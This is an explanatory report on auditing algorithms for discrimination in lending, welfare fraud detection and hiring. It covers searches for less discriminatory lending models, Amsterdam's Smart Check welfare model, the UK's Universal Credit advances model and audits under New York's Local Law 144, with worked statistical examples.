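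Fear of disparate treatment claims makes the search harder. Many lenders keep estimated race from model builders, and one engineer said that builders could not see the results of a failed test and had to change the model without knowing what was wrong. Another institution gives builders an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because 150 rounds of trial and error would amount to using race indirectly. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' own networks, so the study is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

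#### What counts as an alternative

Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory alternative as a model that one can reasonably project to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. The definition requires a projection because good results on past data are not enough evidence. With hindsight, anyone can write a rule that approves exactly the past borrowers who repaid and, among a later set of applicants, approves the same share of each group. The rule would look perfect on both sets of records but be useless for deciding on new applicants.

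They also examined whether fairness and accuracy must conflict. If groups repay at different rates, a model that predicted perfectly would approve them at different rates, so at some level of accuracy a trade-off is unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, here giving both equal weight. A rule with no gap between groups can match any model whose usefulness is no higher than

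$$U^*=1-\min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\frac{n_2}{n_-}\right)(b_1-b_2)$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with b₁ the higher. With 1,000 people in each group and repayment rates of 80% and 60%, U* is about 0.86. Lenders often report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the highest value this same measure reaches at any cut-off, and one of Black and colleagues' interviewees used 0.5 as the example of a lender's existing model. A model at that level is nowhere near the point where a trade-off becomes mathematically necessary.

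The theorem assumes that someone knows in advance who will repay, so it shows that a fairer rule could exist, but not that a lender could find one with the data it has. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but that a close approximation is feasible for someone with full information about the population.

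#### What simple searches find

They then tried a simple search on two public datasets. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, sampled up to 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured that model's gap on another.

On an income dataset, the gap shrank for every type of model. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, retraining on resampled data narrowed the gap by about one percentage point and slightly improved usefulness. For single decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 points with no statistically significant loss of usefulness. For logistic regression, a simpler type of model, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but usefulness also fell significantly. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no reliable improvement.

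Even when the search worked for random forests, the chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data only about a third of the time. A lender that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, and a court should not treat such a rejection as proof of bad faith.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the complaint that such a search could go on forever. It proposes stopping when the expected benefit of training another model no longer exceeds the cost. If each model costs $500 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at $50,000, the lender would stop once the next model is expected to reduce the gap by less than 0.01 points. The lender can't know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit for it from the models trained so far.

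On public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. Expense is therefore a weak excuse for a lender that stops after one attempt. But the guarantee covers only repeated runs of the same training process. Even after further runs stop helping, a lender could still find a much fairer model by changing the inputs or the outcome the model predicts.

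### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The law has never specified how much loss in performance a lender must accept when switching to an alternative model. Hays and colleagues cite the US housing department, which said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" and in 2023 that an alternative is not ruled out merely because it has some cost. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), lenders that accept some loss tend to use one of a few working limits. The alternative may have to perform within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within the current model's margin of error, or beat an earlier model the lender used.

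A limit based on the margin of error depends on how much data the lender has. A model that is 85% accurate on 10,000 loans has a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way. On a million loans the margin is 0.07 points, so the largest lenders would have to give up the least accuracy.

Many of Black and colleagues' interviewees described modelling teams that would accept no loss of accuracy. One said that modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept a smaller loss to reduce a disparity.

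Modellers have reason to resist even a small loss of accuracy, which can be expensive across a large portfolio. One extra default per thousand loans, at $5,000 each, costs a lender with a million loans $5 million. Lenders may also tolerate a model's declining accuracy only because retraining costs money. Still, a court or regulator can use the comparison. A lender that accepts a 2.5% loss for its own convenience needs a good explanation for refusing a 0.1% loss that would narrow a racial gap.

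A lender has repayment records only for people its current model approved, so it cannot test an alternative model on the applicants whom only the alternative would accept. This problem, known as selective labels, complicates the argument for both sides, because any measured loss or gain in accuracy leaves out the people who would benefit most from the change.

#### Upstart

Upstart, an online lending platform, considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, ran a kind of paired test by requesting quotes for applicants who differed only in their college. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. The test showed that an applicant's college could greatly affect the cost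 of a loan, but it included too few quotes to show how Upstart's borrowers fared in general.

Upstart then voluntarily agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitor its model. The firm published four reports and searched for less discriminatory alternatives. The arrangement ended in 2024 with the firm and Upstart at an impasse over how to judge whether an alternative performed well enough to adopt. More testing could not resolve their disagreement about how much performance Upstart should give up.

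#### Earnest

The student lender Earnest also used information about colleges. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its model scored applicants partly on the share of their college's former students who had defaulted on loans. She alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing, but in July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million and set up regular fair-lending testing.

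A drop-one analysis could have tested the college default rate in an afternoon, so this case did not depend on any dispute about advanced search methods. The case rested partly on Massachusetts consumer protection law, which the CFPB's 2026 change to Regulation B does not alter. But Earnest generally can't ask student borrowers their race, so its new tests will probably have to estimate it from names and addresses.

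## Welfare: which mistakes are counted

A lender learns whether the people it approves repay, but not whether the people it rejects would have. A welfare agency that uses software to look for fraud has the opposite problem. Caseworkers check the claims that the software flags, so the agency learns which flags were wrong. It usually pays the other claims without checking them, so it never learns which of them were fraudulent.

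A flag can burden even someone who has done nothing wrong. In Amsterdam, an investigator who receives a flagged welfare application can ask for the applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home. An auditor checking whether mistaken flags fall more heavily on one group than another can reach different answers depending on how they count the mistakes.

### Four measures of the same model

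Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to predict which welfare applications were "investigation-worthy". The city gave its code and aggregate test results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Auditors start from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by whether the model flagged them and whether it was right. For Smart Check, "right" means that a caseworker agreed the application needed investigating, not that anyone proved fraud. Scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group and rounded, the published percentages for the original model give these counts:

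| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation-worthy (true positives) | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not investigation-worthy (false positives) | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, investigation-worthy (false negatives) | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not investigation-worthy (true negatives) | 226 | 393 |

The same counts produce several measures of fairness. The simplest is the share of each group that the model flags, whether or not the flags are right. The other three divide the group's false positives by different totals. The false positive rate divides them by the number of people who should not be flagged, the false discovery rate by the number who are flagged, and the false positive share by the number in the whole group.

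| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |

Two accurate descriptions of the model's mistakes suggest bias against different groups. Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against foreigners. But flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to need no investigation, which suggests the model was too quick to suspect Dutch applicants.

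### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement comes from a difference in base rates, the share of each group that caseworkers judged worth investigating. In these figures, that share is 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 47.0% for Dutch applicants.

Call the base rate p. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate. The link between these quantities and the false positive rate (FPR) takes four steps:

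1. In a group of N people, Np are investigation-worthy, and the model correctly flags Np × TPR of them.
2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore Np × TPR × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
4. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate.

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

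The Amsterdam figures fit this identity.

| | p/(1−p) | (1−PPV)/PPV | TPR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 43.9% |
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 25.9% |

If the city improved the model until two-thirds of flags were right in both groups and it caught half of the investigation-worthy applications in both, the last two factors would be equal, but the first would not. The false positive rate would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 22% for Dutch ones. Further work on the model could not close that gap while keeping the other two measures equal, unless the base rates converged or the model stopped wrongly flagging anyone.

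The city could equalise the false positive rates by letting the true positive rates differ instead. If two-thirds of flags were correct and the false positive rate was 30% in both groups, the model would have to flag 68% of the Dutch applications that warranted investigation and only 41% of the non-Dutch ones. Dutch applicants who had made mistakes could then complain of unequal treatment.

The identity rules out equality on all three measures at once when base rates differ and the model makes mistakes. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, that reducing bias on the false positive rate is mathematically guaranteed to make it worse on another measure. The identity does not imply this, because a crude model may still have room to improve on several of the measures together.

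The base rates may be unreliable because they come from caseworkers' judgements. Lighthouse Reports warns that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people as worth investigating. If caseworkers had misjudged just 34 of the 354 non-Dutch applicants counted as correctly flagged, the non-Dutch false discovery rate would rise to 39.7%, and Dutch applicants would no longer fare worse on any of the four measures.

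### How Amsterdam tried to remove the bias

Amsterdam took more care over bias than other agencies Lighthouse Reports has investigated. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

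The city trained Smart Check on past investigations. It admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise. The past investigations were also an unrepresentative sample. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while the manual process flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

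The model was of a type designed to be easy to explain. It used 15 characteristics to score each application, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. None of the characteristics explicitly recorded sex, racial background or another protected characteristic, though the designers knew that some could act as proxies.

#### The choice of false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric measured the model's efficiency and captured too little of the overall effect on vulnerable people.

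That is a defensible choice for a city deciding how much unwarranted suspicion each community should bear, but it is less fair to individuals than it sounds. With the base rates above, a false positive share of 15% in both groups would mean flagging 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 28% of the Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had done nothing wrong. The false positive rate comes closer to measuring what matters to an honest applicant, which is how likely the city is to investigate her anyway.

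#### The first test and the reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

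The manual process was also biased. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Replacing caseworkers with the original model would have changed who was wrongly investigated and, overall, increased the bias against vulnerable groups.

Developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose caseworkers had labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants investigation-worthy. A developer can count each investigation-worthy Western case as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, then swap these weights for the cases that were in order. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to treat proxies for nationality as signs of trouble. Amsterdam shifted its weights in these directions.

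The reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure, leaving Western and non-Western applicants with almost the same false positive share. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as one would expect after an adjustment aimed at a different measure. The original model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants. The reweighting, which the city intended to correct only disparities by nationality, widened that difference.

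### The pilot that reversed the bias

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming welfare applications, and this time a flag led to a real investigation. Bias reappeared, but in most comparisons it now disadvantaged the group that had fared better under the original model. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

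The pilot also failed on the city's other aims. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find something barely changed from the manual process. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

The failure arose partly because the model was trained on data in which more than half the cases warranted investigation. A threshold that suited those data flagged too many people in a population where far fewer cases did. Suppose a model catches 50% of bad applications and wrongly flags 35% of good ones. If half of all applications are bad, 41% of its flags are wrong. If 7% are bad, 90% of its flags are wrong, even though neither error rate has changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess flagging.

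The reversal is harder to explain. One possibility is drift, a change in a system's performance after deployment because the people or conditions differ from those in its test data. The applicants of summer 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, and investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Chance may also have contributed, since rates are unstable when a three-month pilot is divided into small groups, and Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence intervals for the gaps. None of these explanations makes the earlier test more useful. The city had measured and corrected bias on past applications, then measured again and found near equality between Western and non-Western applicants, but that result did not hold when the model went live.

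The pilot might have been more informative if the city had kept the manual process running alongside it. The model completely replaced screening by caseworkers, so nobody could tell whether caseworkers would have shown the same new biases with the same applicants. An agency can avoid this problem by sending a random share of applications through the old process.

#### What the journalists could check

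Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. The city returned confusion matrices for eight demographic divisions, three datasets and the two versions of the model. This let outsiders compare measures that the city had not chosen, but they had to trust the city not to supply wrong or invented figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, and its results largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

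The city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. The overall findings were the same, but small differences between groups deserve little weight. The matrices also cover one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show how the model treated non-Dutch mothers, for example.

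### Britain's Universal Credit advances model

Britain still uses a similar kind of model. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. High-scoring requests go to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay.

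DWP published its first detailed fairness results in July 2025, in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests made in the year to March 2025. For each group, it reports the share of requests that the model refers as high risk and the share of those referrals in which the caseworker refuses payment. DWP counts these refusals as correct referrals, so the second measure is what is usually called the positive predictive value.

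DWP divides each group's figure by that of a comparison group, so 1.00 means parity. It borrows the four-fifths rule and calls any result outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable".

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
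| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer a request from someone aged 55 to 65 as one from someone aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were only 58% as likely to be correct. People over 65 make up just 0.1% of the data, because they can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, so the figure of 49 for them is less alarming than it looks.

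#### Characteristics left untested

DWP tested only age, one of the nine protected characteristics in Britain's Equality Act. It knows claimants' ages from their dates of birth, but for most other characteristics it relies on an optional questionnaire. It analyses the responses only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Fewer than 70% of the claimants the model referred as high risk had done so.

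The threshold guards against a real error, since people who answer the optional questions may differ from people who don't, but because of it DWP published nothing on race, sex or religion. The 70% requirement may also be hardest to meet among referred claimants, if people making fraudulent requests tend to skip those questions. DWP could publish estimates with a warning and a range, as lending auditors do when they have to infer race.

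DWP says that the figures for couples, illness and nationality cannot stand in for protected characteristics such as marriage, disability or race. An earlier internal analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The legal charity Public Law Project obtained that analysis under freedom of information rules.

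#### When two measures count as consistent

DWP treats a result as good when its two measures are consistent. If a group makes more fraudulent requests, the model should refer that group more often, and the referrals should prove correct. In practice, DWP checks whether the two measures are both above or both below 1.00. It therefore approved the results for younger claimants, couples and people reporting an illness, and marked the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals as needing further work.

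This test can approve a poor result. Couples pass because both their figures are below 1.00, but a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. If 40% of referrals of single people were correct, fewer than 10% of referrals of couples would be. The model sends caseworkers almost as large a share of couples' requests as of single people's, and finds far less fraud among them. Couples are among the groups the model treats worst on the false discovery rate.

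The results for non-UK nationals show the same conflict as in Amsterdam. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals, so an auditor who cared only about the false discovery rate would find nothing wrong. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so it must also have wrongly referred about 2.3 times as large a share of their requests. By the measure Amsterdam chose, this would be a serious disparity.

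All of this assumes the caseworker's decision is correct. Anyone refused payment counts as a correct referral, even an honest claimant who could not produce the right documents. If recent arrivals find it harder to prove their circumstances, their referrals will look more accurate than they are. However, caseworkers do not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral, so neither should directly influence their judgement.

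### "Reasonable and proportionate"

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact" and that it remained "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model. It gave four main reasons: a person makes every decision, the two measures agreed for some groups, payments for approved requests arrived a median of one day later than payments for requests that no fraud control had stopped, and the model was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud. DWP also promised to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies.

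The last reason is weaker than it sounds because it compares the model's success rate with that of random selection, and DWP's assessment gives neither figure. If 5% of requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good as chance would be right about 15% of the time, and about 85% of the people it referred would have done nothing wrong. If 20% were fraudulent, about 40% of referrals would be mistaken. DWP already sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk, so it has the data to estimate false positive rates, at least for the larger groups.

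The one-day delay is a median, so half of the approved requests may have taken longer. Even one day can matter to someone who has asked for an advance because they have no money.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, examined the model in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). It drew attention to the burden on people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals, who have to find and supply extra evidence more often than the results justify. It recommended that DWP build on its use of data analytics, taking account of cost-effectiveness, and did not tell the department to stop using the model.

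Cost-effectiveness is difficult to judge from the public figures. The NAO reports DWP's estimate that the model saved £4.4 million over three years. DWP paid out about £800 million in advances in 2024–25, so the saving is around 0.2% of spending on advances. DWP has no separate figure for what the model costs to build and run. Its stronger argument is about deterrence and scale. It cites an earlier NAO finding of around 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, and says the model helped to more than halve the problem. Other controls were operating at the same time, so the model's share of that improvement is unclear. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the Public Law Project has questioned whether the benefits make the tool proportionate.

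Other critics object to how little outsiders can see. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that obtained internal documents, says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million claims a year with consistent, statistically significant bias. In its official transparency record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (also the title of the fairness assessment), DWP withholds the scale of use, the model's architecture and the datasets. DWP argues that publishing these details would help fraudsters. That is plausible for the inputs and thresholds, but it is hard to see how a fraudster could exploit the share of referrals that turn out to be wrong.

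#### The Independent Monitoring Authority's decision

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of European citizens who stayed in Britain under the Brexit agreements. It looked into complaints that the advances model discriminated by nationality, and on 6 August 2026 it decided to take no further action. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA saw classified information from DWP, including during a site visit, and this assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA also relied on DWP's July 2025 assessment and on work by the NAO and the data protection regulator. It concluded that the citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model.

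The stated reasons do not fully support that conclusion. Smart Check also had no explicit protected characteristics among its inputs, yet its original version flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often. The assessment that the IMA cites reports that DWP's model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. European citizens are only some of those non-UK nationals, and their referral rate could be much lower than the group's average. The IMA may have seen evidence of this in the classified material, but outsiders cannot check because neither body has published a separate figure for European citizens.

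#### Evidence since the 2025 assessment

Amsterdam's experience suggests that DWP's results will soon be out of date. According to the NAO, DWP feeds caseworkers' decisions back into the model, which can change its behaviour, so the department has to keep reassessing the model's fairness. In the transparency record, DWP commits to retraining the model whenever an assessment finds disparities. Retraining could reduce the gaps for older claimants and non-UK nationals, or create new ones for other groups, as reweighting did for parents in Amsterdam.

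DWP does not appear to have published a newer fairness assessment. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee released in September, concerns an "effectiveness assessment" of the model. In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals had been upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. The minister said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review, so the reply can be accurate without showing whose requests are referred.

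DWP is also testing another model, which chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff again make all the decisions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the trial in November. A review is far more demanding for claimants than a one-day delay, because they normally have two weeks to supply evidence and risk having their payments suspended if they miss the deadline.

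DWP selects existing reviews mostly with simple rules, and the NAO's figures for them give a baseline for the new model. Staff completed 924,000 reviews in 2024–25 and found an error in about 20% of them. In the other 740,000 or so, they found nothing wrong, which is a false discovery rate of roughly 80%. A more accurate model could spare many of these claimants a review, provided DWP used it to review fewer claims. The savings target suggests DWP will not cut reviews, since it expects the programme's total savings to grow from £581 million by March 2025 to £13.6 billion by March 2030.

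## Who carries out audits, what they can see and whether the rules are obeyed

DWP tested its own model, decided which characteristics to examine and chose which figures to release. Its calculations may be correct, but outsiders have to trust it about everything it left out. The same problem arises in hiring and lending whenever an organisation controls an audit that could harm its interests.

### Internal, commissioned and outside audits

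In an internal audit, the vendor or deployer checks its own system, as DWP did. In a commissioned audit, it pays another firm to check the system, which is the usual way to comply with New York's Local Law 144. An outside audit is carried out by people the organisation did not hire, such as journalists, academics or a regulator, as when the Student Borrower Protection Center tested Upstart.

An auditor is independent if the audited organisation cannot steer the result, for example through the auditor's pay, the choice of data or control over publication.

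Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, and a vendor can hire a different auditor each time, so an auditor who depends on the vendor's fees has a reason to keep it happy. The city's rules allow auditors to charge for the audit but disqualify anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either.

Whoever controls the data can change an audit's result even if the auditor is honest. Suppose 600 men and 600 women apply in each quarter of the year, and a tool's long-run selection rates are 50% for men and 39% for women, an impact ratio of 0.78. In any one quarter, the ratio has about a 35% chance of reaching 0.8 by luck. If the vendor can choose the best of four quarters to hand over, the chance rises to about 82%. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, mention the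 term "discrimination-hacking" for this kind of selection. They compared audits from 2023 and 2024 and found that some of the newer ones seemed to reuse the earlier period's data, while others used newer data or a mixture.

Publication matters because an auditor who may report only to the client cannot warn anyone else. The pymetrics data agreement, which allowed redactions but no veto, was a workable compromise. An analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes similar terms that the AI company Anthropic has proposed for developers of the most advanced models. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would see its unredacted risk reports. They could publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

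### Three levels of access

Independent auditors can support only the claims their access lets them check. Access can mean sending queries to the system, inspecting the model's internals, or examining the related documents and data and interviewing the staff who work with it. Each kind of access would support different claims about the tool that screened Ruth.

| Access | A claim the auditor could support | A claim the auditor could not support |
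|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The tool gives this CV a lower score under a woman's name | Last year's female applicants did as well as the men |
| The model's internals | The score never depends on career gaps | Employers use the cut-off that the vendor recommends |
| Documents, data and staff | The tool recommended 60% of men and 46% of women last year | The tool would treat an unfamiliar CV format fairly |

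An auditor with query access can only submit applications and see the results. This is enough for a paired test, and a failure found this way is real regardless of how the model works internally. But an application with 30 yes-or-no features can be filled out in more than a billion ways, so the auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. The vendor might also have connected the auditor to a different version of the system from the one its customers use. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access, partly because it lets them test a system without exposing the vendor's trade secrets.

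An auditor with access to a model's internals can read its rules, weights or code. If the model is a points scheme, the auditor can confirm in minutes that an input has no effect on anyone's score, which no realistic number of queries could prove. Reading the weights of a large neural network establishes much less. The auditor can also check how the vendor built the model, but a sound method does not guarantee fair results. At pymetrics, for example, models trained under a constraint against adverse impact still produced disparities among real applicants.

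To learn how people use a tool, an auditor needs records, such as applicants' results and customers' settings and complaints, and help from staff who can explain them. An auditor who has last year's results can calculate impact ratios without access to the tool, but may be unable to find the cause of a gap, as in Barcelona, where the vendor withheld its matching logic. The conclusions also depend on whether the records are complete and genuine. A company can behave differently when it knows auditors are watching.

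These kinds of access complement one another. For example, an auditor with the full source code but no applicant records cannot tell how women fared. Local Law 144 does not specify which kinds an auditor should have. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Auditors who are freest to speak tend to have the least access to the systems they audit. The Student Borrower Protection Center could say what it liked about Upstart, but it had only the loan quotes that any customer could request. Relman Colfax, which later monitored Upstart's lending model, could search for alternatives to the model, but only with Upstart's agreement.

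### Why an employer's silence may be lawful

Local Law 144 requires employers to post a summary of each audit on their websites. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

This does not prove that hundreds of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the city's test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

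Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work sample 35% each. The score is not the heaviest criterion, so the employer can conclude that the tool needs no audit, even if a low score ruins many people's chances. If the employer raised the score's weight to 40% and cut the other two to 30% each, the law would apply. The employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to publish it.

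An employer with no audit on its website may therefore not use such a tool, may use one in a way the law does not cover, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these employers apart. Bommasani and colleagues cite this problem as one reason the law has had limited effect.

When employers disclose neither their use of AI nor an audit, applicants often do not know that a tool screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, made this point in a newsletter that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

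### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, while an industry survey found that more than 98% use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the rate of non-compliance can't be calculated from these two figures.

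At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' result that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8, because the first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, at least one will do so about 56% of the time. That calculation treats the ratios as independent, which they are not, but it shows that most audits can contain a ratio below 0.8 even when most ratios are above it.

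All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some may be due to chance in small groups.

The ratios themselves are less reliable than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each group's selection rate:

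$$\frac{s}{a+x}\le \text{selection rate}\le\frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, leaves out those 40 and comes to 0.90. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140 and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were women whom the tool selected, the women's rate would be 85 out of 140 and the ratio would be 1.21.

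On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8, though they accept that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 20 of the 40 would then be women, and the ratio could fall to 0.75.

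About 16% of the reports used test data, and some audits contained no information about real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group a similar result, so the ratios would have looked good however the tool behaved. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Readers often could not tell what an audit covered. The job was unclear in 62% of audits, and 86% did not give the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with identical results, so the audits probably shared an underlying analysis. More than half of all the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one.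 Auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group.

### Selective publication

One auditor in the collection declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have published only the audits they liked.

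If employers with poor ratios publish less often, published audits will show better ratios than audits across the whole market. Suppose there are several markets where 1,000 employers have audited their tools and 100 have published the results. In each market, 90 of the 100 published audits show good ratios.

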